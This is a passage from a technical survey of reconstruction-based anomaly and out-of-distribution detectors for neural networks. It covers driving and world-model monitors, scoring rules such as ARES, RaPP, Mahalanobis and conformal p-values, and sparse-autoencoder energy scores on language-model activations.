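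A correlation of 0.92 is high, but one stretch of road is little evidence, and the change of road halfway along contributes to the figure. If both errors are low on the path and high on the street, they will correlate strongly over the whole stretch even if, within each part, the reconstruction error is no higher for bad steering decisions than for good ones. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the score can help recognise an unfamiliar road than that it can help find individual mistakes on a familiar one.

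The reconstruction error indicated how well the network recognised the road, and the vehicle slowed down when the error rose. If the vehicle's map showed an intersection ahead, a sudden rise in the error also helped confirm that the vehicle had reached it.

Pomerleau's most ambitious use of the score was to choose between networks. He trained one network on one-lane roads and another on two-lane roads. Each had a low reconstruction error on images of its own road type and a high error on images of the other. The vehicle ran its networks in parallel and followed the one with the lowest error, and it drove on one-, two- and four-lane roads at up to 30 miles per hour. Each network could be trained separately, so adding another did not require retraining the rest. If all the errors were high, the system could also detect that none of its networks suited the road, which a method that only ranks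 the networks cannot do.

Pomerleau called it a serious drawback of the shared hidden layer that reconstruction forces the hidden units to encode everything in the image, including details that don't matter for steering. As in the linear case, reconstruction favours whatever varies most across the pixels, so a shadow that covers 100 pixels counts ten times as much as a lane marker that covers 10 and varies equally in brightness. With few hidden units, the network could encode the shadow instead of the marker.

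Pomerleau had not observed any such harm in his tests, and he reported that the psychologist Mark Gluck had often found that learning to reconstruct improved a network's generalisation. If the problem did arise, Pomerleau suggested giving each task its own hidden units. That would protect the steering, but it would also remove the shared layer that connects the reconstruction error to the steering error, in effect turning the decoder back into a separate autoencoder. He left open whether the reconstruction error would still predict steering mistakes.

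*Reliability Estimation for Neural Network Based Autonomous Driving* (Pomerleau, 1994) limits this method to "a restricted class" of multilayer perceptrons. The method depends on a small hidden layer and a narrow range of training situations, and a large modern network may have neither.

Amini, Schwarting and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Autoencoder for End-to-End Control of Autonomous Driving with Novelty Detection*, used the shared design again, with a deeper network. A *variational autoencoder* produces a mean and a standard deviation for each number in its code, then draws the number at random from the distribution they define. Amini and colleagues used a code of 25 numbers and trained one of them to equal the curvature of the vehicle's path, which served as the steering command. The decoder reconstructed the image from all 25.

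To score an image, the network draws several codes and decodes each one. It then compares the image with the average reconstruction, giving less weight to differences at pixels where the reconstructions vary widely. Amini and colleagues detected over 97% of frames from a different time of day and every camera malfunction in their dataset.

This design eases Pomerleau's worry, because 24 numbers can describe shadows and other cars while one is reserved for steering. But it also makes the two tasks less dependent on each other, so the decoder could redraw an image well from those 24 numbers even when the steering number is wrong. The reported detections do not show whether this happens, because a change from day to night alters almost every pixel, and a detector can pick that up without any information about steering.

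Training a model and its monitor together also makes the monitor harder to change, because changing it can mean retraining the whole model. *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (2022) contrasts autoencoders attached to a finished model with a network that learns classification and reconstruction jointly. Ferreira and colleagues raise the retraining problem for classifiers that learn to reject uncertain inputs, and add that such designs are poorly suited to the common practice of building on an existing open-source model.

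An engineer could avoid retraining the monitored model by freezing it and training only the new decoder. However, a classifier may have discarded details that its task does not require, such as the colour of the wall behind a kitten. The decoder could not reliably recover that colour, so it would reconstruct ordinary pictures with large errors. Joint training prevents this by making the hidden layer keep the details the decoder needs, but Pomerleau was worried about this effect on the hidden layer.

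### World models

Some systems already contain a decoder because they need one for training. In model-based reinforcement learning, an agent learns a *world model*, a network that predicts how its surroundings will respond to an action. The *policy*, the network that chooses actions, can then practise on these predictions instead of in the real environment. Engineers usually discard the world model after training. *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference* (Domberg and Schildbach, 2025) keeps it running as a monitor, using the DreamerV3 algorithm.

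At each time step, DreamerV3 encodes the current observation and combines the result with a memory of earlier steps to form an internal state. The policy chooses an action from this state. The world model predicts the next state, the policy chooses an action for that predicted state, and so on for 16 steps. A decoder turns each predicted state into a predicted observation, $\hat{x}$. Once the real observations $x$ have arrived, the error for step $t$ is

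$$e_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16}\lvert \hat{x}_{t+i} - x_{t+i}\rvert$$

This also tests the transitions between observations, because the world model has learned which observation should follow which. A drone can have an ordinary position and velocity at every moment while moving from one moment to the next in a way its motors could not have caused. An autoencoder that receives one observation at a time might still copy each observation well.

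The average error for a simulated walking figure was at most 2 until Domberg and Schildbach increased gravity by 50%. The figure fell to its knees and kept trying to get up, and the error rose with each fall. They also flew a real quadcopter around a square and hit it with a broomstick. The error peaked at the blow and then returned to its previous level. The error fluctuated more than in a simulation of the same flight, because the world model had learned from a simulator that did not match the real drone exactly.

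The result was less clear-cut for a simulated robot arm that picked up a ball and held it at a target. The error settled at about 0.4 while the arm held the ball, and rose to about 1.0 when Domberg and Schildbach tripled the gear ratio of the elbow to imitate a defective joint. But it had peaked at about 1.5 early in the run, while the arm was working normally and moving the ball into place. A fixed threshold low enough to catch the defective elbow would therefore also have raised a false alarm during that normal movement.

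The errors of individual variables were more informative. After the change, the rotational speed of the elbow itself showed the largest discrepancy, while other parts of the arm showed little or none. Domberg and Schildbach found that noise hid some other changes in the average error, but that these changes were noticeable in single variables, and they suggest monitoring those variables or small groups of them.

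The objection about mismatched features applies less to DreamerV3, because its policy acts on the same internal state that the decoder uses to make predictions, and both learn from the same experience. Domberg and Schildbach therefore assume that a noticeable prediction error coincides with a situation the policy has not learned well enough. They do not prove this, and the policy has its own weights, so it could handle a surprising situation well or a predictable one badly. They caution that a prediction error does not necessarily mean danger or misbehaviour.

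### An autoencoder on frozen activations

The remaining option is to freeze the monitored model and train an autoencoder on its activations. An engineer runs the training examples through the model, records their embeddings at a chosen layer, and trains the autoencoder to reconstruct them. In operation, each new input passes through the model, and the autoencoder tries to reconstruct its embedding.

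*Rethinking Reconstruction Autoencoder-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) trains an autoencoder to reconstruct an image classifier's activation vector instead of the image. The autoencoder is trained separately, so the classifier's predictions stay the same. Methods that add an objective to the classifier's training can lower its accuracy on ordinary images.

Residuals are harder to compare for activations than for pixels, because classifiers tend to produce smaller activations for out-of-distribution images, and a small vector leaves a small residual even if the copy is poor. Suppose the autoencoder copies a familiar image's vector of length 10 with an error of 10%, and an unfamiliar image's vector of length 2 with an error of 40%. The residuals have lengths 1 and 0.8, so the familiar image has the larger residual even though its vector was copied more accurately. *Rethinking Reconstruction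 Autoencoder-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* therefore uses a normalised distance.

A detector on activations tests regularities in what the monitored model computes, so it can ignore changes that do not affect the model. But it loses any information the model discarded before the chosen layer. For example, suppose the monitored model sets a valve using only the first of the two thermometers, and its hidden layer holds only that reading. As before, each reading is a deviation from the average.

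If the true temperature is average and the second thermometer fails, the readings might be $(0,2)$. The hidden layer's value is still 0, so both it and the valve setting are correct, and a detector on the activations raises no alarm. An autoencoder on the inputs reconstructs $(1,1)$ and raises an alarm. It has correctly detected a thermometer fault, but one that does not affect the valve.

If the first thermometer fails instead, the readings are $(2,0)$, and the valve setting is wrong. The hidden layer now holds 2, an ordinary value on a warm day, so the detector on the activations again raises no alarm. The autoencoder on the inputs catches this fault, as before. A decoder that reconstructs both readings from the hidden layer would catch it too, since it would predict about 2 for the second thermometer, which reads 0. However, this decoder would also raise the irrelevant alarm in the first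 case.

The adversarial road image gives a stronger case for monitoring activations. A change too small to notice in the pixels moved the steering angle by 26 degrees, so it must have grown as it passed through the network. A detector near the output therefore has a much larger change to detect. But if the altered activations resemble those for a real bend in the road, the autoencoder will reproduce them well and the detector will raise no alarm.

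According to Ferreira and colleagues, early layers stay close to the raw data and later ones hold more of the model's interpretation. They find that the best layer to monitor varies between datasets and that researchers have no settled guidelines for choosing it. Monitoring several layers avoids the choice but needs more computation. Retraining the monitored model changes its activations, so the autoencoder has to learn them again, whichever layer it monitors.

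Researchers also train sparse autoencoders on the frozen activations of language models, usually to interpret the model.

| Attachment | Access needed | Retraining of the monitored model | Assumptions tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate autoencoder on raw inputs | Inputs only (the version that compares labels also needs the model's outputs) | None | Regularities in the inputs, whether or not the monitored model relies on them |
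| Decoder from the monitored model's hidden layer | Hidden activations, and usually control over training | Usually needed, because the hidden layer has to serve both tasks; not needed if the model already has a decoder, as in DreamerV3 | Regularities in the inputs that the shared layer can encode; in a world model, also how one observation follows another |
| Autoencoder on frozen activations | Activations at the chosen layer | None | Regularities in what the monitored model computes at that layer |

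## How the reconstruction error is scored and where the threshold is set

To decide whether to raise an alarm, a detector reduces the residual, $r = x - \hat{x}$, to one score and compares it with a threshold. The choice of score matters because two scores computed from the same residuals can rank inputs in opposite orders.

### Mean squared error and correlation

The mean squared error, $\lVert r\rVert^2/n$, counts an error of a given size equally wherever it occurs and whatever the input is. Goodge, Hooi and colleagues (2022), in *ARES*, spell out the statistical model behind it. If the numbers in a normal residual are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1, the negative log-likelihood of the residual is

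$$-\log p(r) = \frac{n}{2}\log 2\pi + \frac{1}{2}\lVert r\rVert^2$$

The first term is the same for every input, so a larger squared error means a less likely residual. This model is wrong if some normal inputs are harder to copy than others.

Goodge and colleagues imagine a factory that is busy on weekdays and idle at weekends. Weekday readings vary a lot, so the autoencoder reconstructs them with large errors even when nothing is wrong. A little activity on a Sunday should raise an alarm, but it adds only a little error. A detector with a single threshold will therefore tend to flag ordinary weekdays and miss abnormal Sundays. They found a similar pattern in an autoencoder trained on all ten MNIST digits, where an error of 0.06 was high for a 1 or a 9 but low for a 2 or an 8.

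Averaging can also hide a fault in one part of the input. Suppose a machine has 100 sensors whose normal residuals are independent, with a standard deviation of 1. The squared residuals of a normal input then add up to 100 on average. If one sensor is off by 5, the sum rises to about 124, a level that about one normal input in twenty also reaches. The largest single residual would reveal this fault, since 100 healthy sensors rarely produce a deviation above 4. But it would miss a small shift spread over all the sensors, which the average would detect.

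Pomerleau's steering monitor used $1-\rho$ instead, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the image and its reconstruction. This is also a form of squared error, equal to half the mean squared difference between the image and the reconstruction after each is rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

The score is unaffected by differences in overall level and contrast, which suits a camera with varying exposure but not a sensor whose level matters. If the input is $(2,4,6)$ and the reconstruction is $(1,2,3)$, the mean squared error is 4.67 but the correlation error is zero, so a motor whose current had doubled at every frequency could pass the test. The score can also wrongly flag an image with almost no contrast, such as a road in thick fog. After rescaling, most of what remains is camera noise, so the correlation can be close to zero even though the autoencoder copied the fog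 almost perfectly.

### Reconstruction probability

A variational autoencoder can also estimate how large an error to expect, if its decoder outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each number in the input. An and Cho (2015), in *Variational Autoencoder based Anomaly Detection using Reconstruction Probability*, propose a score that uses both. The detector draws $L$ codes for an input, decodes each one, and averages the probability density that the decoded distributions give to the actual input:

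$$\mathrm{RP}(x) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} p\left(x \mid \mu^{(l)}, \sigma^{(l)}\right)$$

A low value suggests an abnormal input. For a single number and a single code, the negative logarithm of this density is, apart from a constant,

$$\log\sigma + \frac{(x-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

An and Cho consider this more principled and objective than the reconstruction error because it takes the variability of the data into account. Suppose $\sigma$ in the factory is 10 on weekdays and 0.5 on Sundays. An error of 3 then adds 0.045 to the second term on a weekday and 18 on a Sunday, although the squared error is 9 on both days.

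However, the $\log\sigma$ term partly undoes this. A weekday reading one standard deviation from its mean scores $\log 10 + 0.5$, or about 2.8. A Sunday reading 2.5 standard deviations from its mean scores $\log 0.5 + 3.125$, or about 2.4. The ordinary weekday still scores as more abnormal than the odd Sunday, because a wide distribution has a low density everywhere. Leaving out $\log\sigma$ would correct this ranking, but the decoder would still have learned $\sigma$ only from normal inputs. If it outputs a large $\sigma$ for an unfamiliar input, that can cancel the large error.

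### Comparison with neighbouring training points

Goodge and colleagues estimate the expected error from training examples, so their score also works with an ordinary autoencoder. They store the code and the reconstruction error of every training example. For a new input, they find the $k$ training examples with the closest codes, $N_k(x)$, and subtract the median of their errors:

$$s_{\text{local}}(x) = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 - \operatorname*{median}_{x'\in N_k(x)}\lVert x'-\hat{x}'\rVert^2$$

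In a digit experiment, a reconstruction error of 0.1 was abnormally high for an input whose neighbours had an average error of 0.02, but normal for one whose neighbours averaged 0.06.

Subtracting a median corrects for the typical size of the errors but not for their spread. Goodge and colleagues observed that the errors of normal test images also varied more where the neighbours' errors were larger. An excess of 0.04 may therefore be unusual among inputs that are easy to copy but ordinary among those that are hard to copy. The score can also fail if the encoder places an abnormal input among complicated normal ones. If a Sunday with some activity is encoded close to busy weekdays, its small error will be well below the neighbours' median, and it will appear more normal than a real weekday.

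The full ARES score therefore adds a second term, which is high when the input's code lies in a sparser region than the codes around it. On MNIST, with nine digits as normal and the tenth as abnormal, ARES reached an average AUROC of 0.93 over the ten choices of abnormal digit. Neither an ordinary nor a variational autoencoder exceeded 0.84. ARES's advantage was much smaller with a single digit as normal (0.979, against at most 0.970), which is expected if the advantage comes from adapting to varied normal data.

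But the 0.93 is weak evidence for the median correction. Goodge and colleagues report that when several classes were normal, the density term alone generally did better than the corrected error. Much of the gain may therefore come from the position of the code, and less from the residual.

Using neighbours also makes the detector sensitive to abnormal images included in the training set by mistake. With ten neighbours and nine digits treated as normal, the AUROC fell from 0.93 to 0.68 when abnormal images made up 0.5% of the training data, and to about chance when they made up 1%. These images belong to the same class as the abnormal test images, so they tend to have similar codes and appear among the test images' neighbours. Using 500 neighbours reduced their influence, raising the AUROC at 0.5% contamination to 0.81 but slightly lowering it on clean data.

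### Differences in the hidden layers

The scores so far compare the input and the reconstruction number by number. Shim, Lim and colleagues, in *RaPP*, compare them in the autoencoder's hidden layers as well. The obvious way to do this would be to match each encoder layer with the corresponding decoder layer. Ordinary training gives no reason for the two to agree, however, because it only compares the input with the final output. Shim and colleagues instead run the reconstruction through the encoder again. If $h_i(x)$ is the vector of activations in encoder layer $i$, and $h_0(x)$ is the input itself, the simpler of their two scores is

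$$s_{\text{RaPP}}(x) = \sum_{i=0}^{\ell}\lVert h_i(x) - h_i(\hat{x})\rVert^2$$

Hidden layers can respond to combinations of pixels such as strokes and corners. If the reconstruction lacks a stroke that covers only a few pixels, the squared error may be small while the activations change considerably.

This score works only if the encoder responds to errors in the reconstruction, and the encoder of the optimal linear autoencoder does not. In the two-sensor network, the faulty reading $(2,0)$ and its reconstruction $(1,1)$ have the same code, so the hidden difference is zero. It is zero for every other input too, because the reconstruction already lies in the learned subspace and projecting it again does not change it. A non-linear encoder can also miss errors in any feature its hidden layers do not respond to.

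Both RaPP scores had mixed results in Goodge and colleagues' comparison. On MNIST with nine normal digits, they reached 0.85 and 0.86, slightly above the best plain autoencoder. On electric current signals with several normal classes, both were below 0.59, while one plain autoencoder reached 0.61.

The second RaPP score first rescales the hidden differences by how much they vary over the training data. The same rescaling is easier to follow when applied to an ordinary residual.

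### Weighting the residual by its covariance

Suppose normal residuals have mean zero and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The eigenvectors $u_1, \dots, u_n$ of $\Sigma$ are directions in which the components of the residual are uncorrelated, and the eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ is the variance along $u_i$. Dividing each component by its standard deviation gives

$$z_i = \frac{u_i\cdot r}{\sqrt{\lambda_i}}$$

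Each $z_i$ now has variance 1, as the Gaussian model behind the squared error requires, so it makes sense to add up their squares:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{(u_i\cdot r)^2}{\lambda_i} = r^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}r$$

The last step holds because $\Sigma^{-1}$ has the same eigenvectors as $\Sigma$, with eigenvalues $1/\lambda_i$. The result is the squared Mahalanobis distance of the residual from zero. In *MaRS*, Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2026) apply this score to an autoencoder that reconstructs the frozen embeddings of medical images. They report that the score detects shifts better than the residual's squared length does.

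Take a residual with two uncorrelated components, whose variances on normal data are 1 and 0.01. Their standard deviations are 1 and 0.1.

| Residual | Squared length | Weighted score | Weighted score with 1 added to each variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, (1.5, 0.05) | 2.25 | 2.5 | 1.13 |
| Abnormal, (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 25.25 | 0.37 |

Squared length wrongly scores the normal residual higher than the abnormal one. The normal residual is longer, but its components are only 1.5 and 0.5 standard deviations from zero, which gives it a weighted score of 2.5. The abnormal residual has a weighted score of 25.25, of which 25 comes from its second component, 5 standard deviations from zero. If the residuals are Gaussian, about 29% of normal inputs have a weighted score above 2.5, and about 3 in a million have one above 25.25. By squared length, nearly half of all normal inputs would score higher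 than the abnormal one.

The weighting can also compensate for a code that is too narrow. With two thermometers, a pressure gauge and a single code unit, many normal inputs had a larger squared error than the faulty reading $(2,0,0)$. Dividing that reading's squared disagreement by the normal variance in the same direction gives a weighted score of $2/0.04 = 50$, while the average score for normal inputs is 2.

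In that example $\Sigma$ has no inverse, because the residual never has any component along the common temperature. A linear autoencoder with $d$ code units always leaves $d$ such directions. Even in a non-linear network, some variances may be so close to zero that rounding errors dominate the score. The usual remedy is regularisation. Adding a constant $c$ to every variance gives

$$s_c(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{(u_i\cdot r)^2}{\lambda_i + c}$$

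The constant $c$ has to be small compared with the variances that matter. With $c = 0.01$, the normal and abnormal residuals in the table score 2.35 and 12.75, so the abnormal one still scores higher. With $c = 1$, they score 1.13 and 0.37, and the ranking is wrong again. As $c$ grows, the score approaches a rescaled squared length of the residual.

Estimating $\Sigma$ takes a lot of data. An embedding of 384 numbers has a covariance matrix with 73,920 distinct entries, and the smallest of Di Salvo and colleagues' training sets contained 1,535 images. With few examples, some estimated variances are too small by chance, and dividing by them exaggerates harmless deviations. Using training residuals makes this worse, because the autoencoder was fitted to those examples and reconstructs them better than new ones. Using residuals from normal inputs kept out of training avoids this second problem.

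Di Salvo and colleagues found that, on microscope images of cells, fewer than a third of the directions held over 90% of the residual variance. Cell images from a different medical application had larger residuals than normal images, and the ratio between the two was on average 1.64 times as high in the low-variance directions as in the high-variance ones. Weighting by the inverse variance benefits from this difference, though it is modest and comes from one pair of datasets.

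The weighted score still uses one covariance matrix for all inputs, so it weights errors the same way on weekdays and Sundays. It can also rise sharply after a harmless change in a direction that normally varies little. If a replacement thermometer reads one degree high, the squared disagreement is 0.5, but the weighted score rises by about 12.5.

It also does not use every kind of information in the residual. Osada, Takahashi and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Reconstruction Error and Typicality-Based Penalty*, give an example with vectors of five components, each with variance 1. The vector $(\sqrt5, 0, 0, 0, 0)$ has a typical length, so a test based on length accepts it, even though one component is unusually large. The example is mild in five dimensions, where a component reaches that size about once in 40 draws. With 784 components, the corresponding vector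 has one component of 28 and 783 zeros. Covariance weighting does not help here because the variances are already equal, but checking the largest component would reveal the problem.

### Percentiles and conformal p-values

A detector also needs a threshold. Petsche and colleagues set theirs by counting standard deviations above the mean training error, but this gives a known false-alarm rate only if the distribution of the errors is known. Kent (*DOODLER*, 2021) argues that the mean squared error of an image approximately follows a gamma distribution, a skewed curve with a long right tail, because the errors at individual pixels look roughly Gaussian. An engineer could fit this curve to the image errors and use its tail to choose a threshold. But the argument is exact only if the pixel errors are independent and have equal variance, and a curve that fits most of the image errors well can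 still be wrong in the tail, where the threshold lies.

Setting the threshold at a percentile of the scores requires no assumption about the shape of their distribution. The engineer runs normal inputs through the trained autoencoder and sets the threshold at, say, the 95th percentile of their scores, as Di Salvo and colleagues do, so that about 5% of normal inputs raise an alarm. These inputs must not come from the training set. If the autoencoder reconstructs its training examples better than new ones, a threshold based on training scores will flag more than 5% of new normal inputs.

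Conformal p-values make this procedure exact. Suppose the engineer has $m$ normal inputs that played no part in training, called the calibration set, with scores $s_1, \dots, s_m$. A new input $x$ with score $s(x)$ gets the p-value

$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s(x)\}}{m+1}$$

where $\#$ counts the calibration inputs that score at least as high as the new one. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, use the same formula with the inequality reversed, because in their notation a low score indicates an outlier.

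With 99 calibration inputs, the denominator is 100. If 4 of the 99 score at least as high as the new input, then $p = 5/100 = 0.05$. If none do, $p = 1/100 = 0.01$, the smallest possible value. The 1 in the numerator counts the new input itself, and without it this p-value would be zero. A detector that flags every input with $p \le 0.05$ has a false-alarm rate of 5%, because a normal input's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, and five of those places give $p \le 0.05$. Ties can only lower the rate.

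This argument requires the calibration inputs and the new input to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this requirement. If a camera is calibrated on summer images but now operates in winter, the requirement fails and the false-alarm rate could be far above 5%. *ConfHit* (2026) mentions extensions of the method to covariate shift.

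The 5% is also an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have collected. In a set of 99 inputs, the largest few scores depend heavily on chance, so the actual false-alarm rate lies between about 2% and 9% for nine sets in ten. With 9,999 inputs, the range narrows to about 4.6% to 5.4%. Bates and colleagues object that a guarantee about the average is of little use to a company with a single dataset. They construct more cautious p-values that are valid for at least a chosen fraction of calibration sets, though using them sometimes means detecting fewer outliers.

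Calibrating the threshold on normal data does not guarantee any detection rate. A detector that assigned random scores regardless of input could be calibrated to flag 5% of normal inputs, but it would flag only 5% of abnormal ones too. Rausch and colleagues' percentile threshold, for example, failed to flag most of the unknown digits. Estimating a detection rate requires examples of the abnormal inputs or an assumption about what they look like.

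### Evidence from successive frames

A camera that takes 20 images a second produces 72,000 an hour, so a false-alarm rate of 1% per image means 720 false alarms an hour, too many for a driver or controller to act on. Most abnormal conditions last longer than one image, so a detector can wait for evidence to build up before raising an alarm, as the Siemens motor monitor did.

Cai and Koutsoukos (2022), in *Real-time out-of-distribution detection in cyber-physical systems with learning-enabled components*, do this for vehicles that rely on neural networks. For each image, a variational autoencoder draws $N$ codes and produces $N$ reconstructions. Each has its own squared error, and comparison with a calibration set turns these errors into p-values $p_1, \dots, p_N$. The detector combines them into one number:

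$$M = \int_0^1 \prod_{k=1}^{N}\varepsilon\,p_k^{\varepsilon-1}\,d\varepsilon$$

The product behaves like a gambler's stake after a series of bets that the p-values will be small. For $\varepsilon = 0.5$, a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the stake by 5, while a p-value of 0.5 multiplies it by about 0.71. Ten p-values of 0.01 turn a stake of 1 into almost 10 million, and ten of 0.5 reduce it to about 0.03. If the p-values are independent and uniformly distributed, the stake stays at 1 on average, so the bets are fair. The integral averages over all values of $\varepsilon$, so the engineer doesn't have to choose one.

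A running total then accumulates the evidence over time:

$$S_t = \max(0,\ S_{t-1} + \log M_t - \delta)$$

The constant $\delta$ pulls the total back towards zero during normal driving, and the detector raises an alarm when $S_t$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$. One tested setting is $N = 10$, $\delta = 6$ and $\tau = 156$. If every p-value were 0.01 and $\varepsilon$ stayed at 0.5, each image would add about 10 to the total, so the alarm would come after 16 images.

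Cai and Koutsoukos acknowledge that the $N$ p-values are not independent, because they all come from one image. If a normal image is hard to copy, all ten reconstructions will probably be poor, and the detector will count the same evidence ten times. The bets are then no longer fair, and the theory gives no false-alarm rate. Their 2020 paper, *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, had described the rate as well calibrated. The 2022 abstract instead reports an experimental result, a very small number of false alarms.

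Their main experiment simulated a car with an emergency braking system. A neural network trained on images with little or no rain estimated the distance to a stationary car ahead. In 92 of 200 simulated drives, the rain gradually increased beyond the training range. In one of these, the distance estimate was wrong by almost 9 metres and the cars collided. Across six settings, the autoencoder detector caught all 92 and raised at most 2 false alarms in the other 108. It responded after 18 to 20 images on average, or about a second, during which a car at 100 km/h covers up to 28 metres.

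The running total accounts for much of this success. Without it, the values of $M$ for normal and abnormal images overlapped by about 32%. But it cannot remove an error that persists over many images. In one normal drive, the autoencoder copied a speed limit sign badly, and the evidence rose until the car had passed the sign. To reduce this effect, Cai and Koutsoukos weight the squared error at each pixel by a saliency map, $w$, like the one in Chen and colleagues' detector:

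$$s_w(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,(x_i-\hat{x}_i)^2$$

The weighted detector gave less importance to the sign but was slower to respond to rain, taking 21 to 24 images. Part of this delay may be appropriate, because light rain barely affected the distance estimate at first. The weighting assumes that the saliency map is still meaningful for an unfamiliar image.

The detector was also tested on real driving data from Ford. It learned from a drive in cloudy weather on freeways and bridges, and the abnormal images came from a sunny residential area. It missed at most 1 of 50 abnormal sequences and raised no false alarms in 50 normal ones. The average delay was 11 to 14 images, or up to two seconds at the camera's slower rate. This was a fairly easy test because both the weather and the type of road had changed.

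These results probably overstate how well the detector would do on new drives, because Cai and Koutsoukos used abnormal drives as well as normal ones to search for values of $\delta$ and $\tau$ that gave short delays and few false alarms. Computing time limits $N$. Ten reconstructions took about 31 milliseconds per image, but twenty took 65, longer than the 50 milliseconds between images in the braking system.

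### When abnormal inputs are rare

Most of a detector's alarms can be false even when its error rates are good. Suppose 1 input in 1,000 is abnormal, and the detector flags 90% of abnormal inputs and 5% of normal ones. Among 100,000 inputs, 100 are abnormal, and the detector catches 90 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 normal inputs. Only 90 of its 5,085 alarms are correct, or about 1.8%.

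The same detector looks much better in a typical benchmark. Goodge and colleagues, for example, test on equal numbers of normal and abnormal inputs. With that mixture, about 95% of the detector's alarms would be correct. AUROC would be the same in both settings because it does not depend on the proportion of abnormal inputs.

The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.09%, without any loss of detection, for half the alarms to be correct when 1 input in 1,000 is abnormal. A second check on each flagged input can help. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently of the first, 81 true alarms and about 250 false ones would remain, so about a quarter would be correct. Repeating the check on the next camera image would help less, because a road sign that is hard to copy in one image is usually still there in the next.

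Bates and colleagues address the problem by controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of normal inputs among those flagged. In fraud detection, for instance, a person may have to review each flagged transaction, so this share determines how much of that work is wasted. Bates and colleagues prove that a standard method, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, keeps the rate at or below a target $\alpha$ when applied to conformal p-values, on average over calibration sets. The procedure sorts the p-values of a batch of $b$ inputs from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th p-value is at most $k\alpha/b$, and flags the first $k$ inputs.

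The p-values all depend on the same calibration set, so not every method of combining them is safe. Fisher's test, which adds up the logarithms of the p-values to check whether a batch contains any outliers, assumes that they are independent. Bates and colleagues show that with a large calibration set and a batch three times its size, a test designed to have a 5% false alarm rate has a rate of about 20.5%.

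Controlling the false discovery rate when abnormal inputs are rare also takes a large calibration set. In a batch of 1,000 inputs with a target rate of 10%, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure flags a single outlier only if its p-value is at most 0.0001. The smallest possible p-value from $m$ calibration inputs is $1/(m+1)$, so with fewer than 9,999 of them the procedure cannot flag that outlier, however large its reconstruction error.

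## Reconstructing the activations of language models

A language model learns to predict each *token* of a text, usually a word or part of a word, from the tokens before it. Bui and Marks could call a picture of clothing out-of-distribution because they knew that their autoencoder had trained only on digits. It is much harder to tell whether a text is out-of-distribution for a large language model. The training data include much of the public internet, from sonnets to source code, so a prompt that looks odd to an engineer may resemble thousands of training examples. Companies also often keep the exact contents of the data secret.

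*At the Edge of Understanding* (Suresh, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) therefore looks for unusual activations instead of unusual text. Each layer of a language model computes an embedding for every token. Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with about eight billion parameters, has 32 layers, and each embedding has 4,096 numbers. An autoencoder can learn the regularities of these embeddings without a definition of normal text, although someone still has to choose the texts that produce them.

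### A wide code with few active units

The usual choice for language models is a sparse autoencoder. If $x$ is the embedding of one token, the network computes

$$z = \max(0,\ Wx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = Dz$$

where $z$ is the code and the maximum applies to each number separately. Researchers call the units of the code *features*. Each feature has its own direction, a column of $D$, and the reconstruction is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the feature's activation. The hope is that each direction stands for something a person can recognise, such as a topic or a grammatical role.

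The sparse autoencoder that Suresh and colleagues used for Llama has 65,536 features for 4,096 numbers, so its width does nothing to prevent copying. Training prevents it by minimising

$$\lVert x - Dz\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i z_i$$

The second term adds $\lambda$ to the loss for every unit of activation, so the network can lower its loss by finding directions that recur in the training data and describing each embedding with a few of them. The columns of $D$ all have length 1, because otherwise the network could shrink the penalty by making the activations tiny and the columns long. Another design, the *top-k* sparse autoencoder, drops the penalty and sets all but the $k$ largest activations to zero.

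The two designs respond differently to a broken assumption. Suppose that embeddings have ten numbers and that exactly one of them is above zero in every training example, each equally often. A sparse autoencoder with ten features can describe every example with one active feature, whereas a linear bottleneck would need nearly ten units. If a new embedding has two numbers above zero, a top-k network with $k=1$ reproduces only one of them, so the residual reveals the anomaly. A network with the penalty activates both features and reproduces the embedding almost perfectly, so its residual looks normal and the only sign of the anomaly is that two features are active instead of one.

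### The energy score

Suresh and colleagues therefore use both the residual and the code, and only sparse autoencoders with the penalty, since a top-k network fixes the number of active features in advance. Their *energy score* is

$$F(x) = \frac{1}{s}\,\lVert x - Dz\rVert^2 + \sum_i z_i\,\log\frac{1-p_i}{p_i}$$

Here $p_i$ is the fraction of the autoencoder's training examples on which feature $i$ was active, and $s$ is the median squared error on those examples.

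The second term gives rare features more weight. A feature with an activation of 2 adds $2\log 999$, or 13.8, if it was active on one training example in a thousand, but only 1.7 if it was active on 30% of examples.

If features switched on independently, summing $\log\frac{1-p_i}{p_i}$ over the active features would give the negative log-probability of that set of features, up to an additive constant. Suresh and colleagues also multiply each term by the activation, so the score doesn't separate a feature's rarity from its strength. In the ten-number example, every $p_i$ is 0.1, so a normal embedding with one activation of 2 scores 4.4 and the abnormal one with two activations of 2 scores 8.8. But a normal embedding with a single activation of 4 also scores 8.8.

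Another drawback of treating the features separately is that two common features add little to the score when they occur together, even if they never did in training. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) reports that a substantial fraction of features are active on 10% to 50% of tokens, and that many of these carry real information, such as how far a token is from the start of its sentence. A feature's weight in the energy score falls to zero if it is active on 50% of tokens, and above that the feature lowers the score when it is active.

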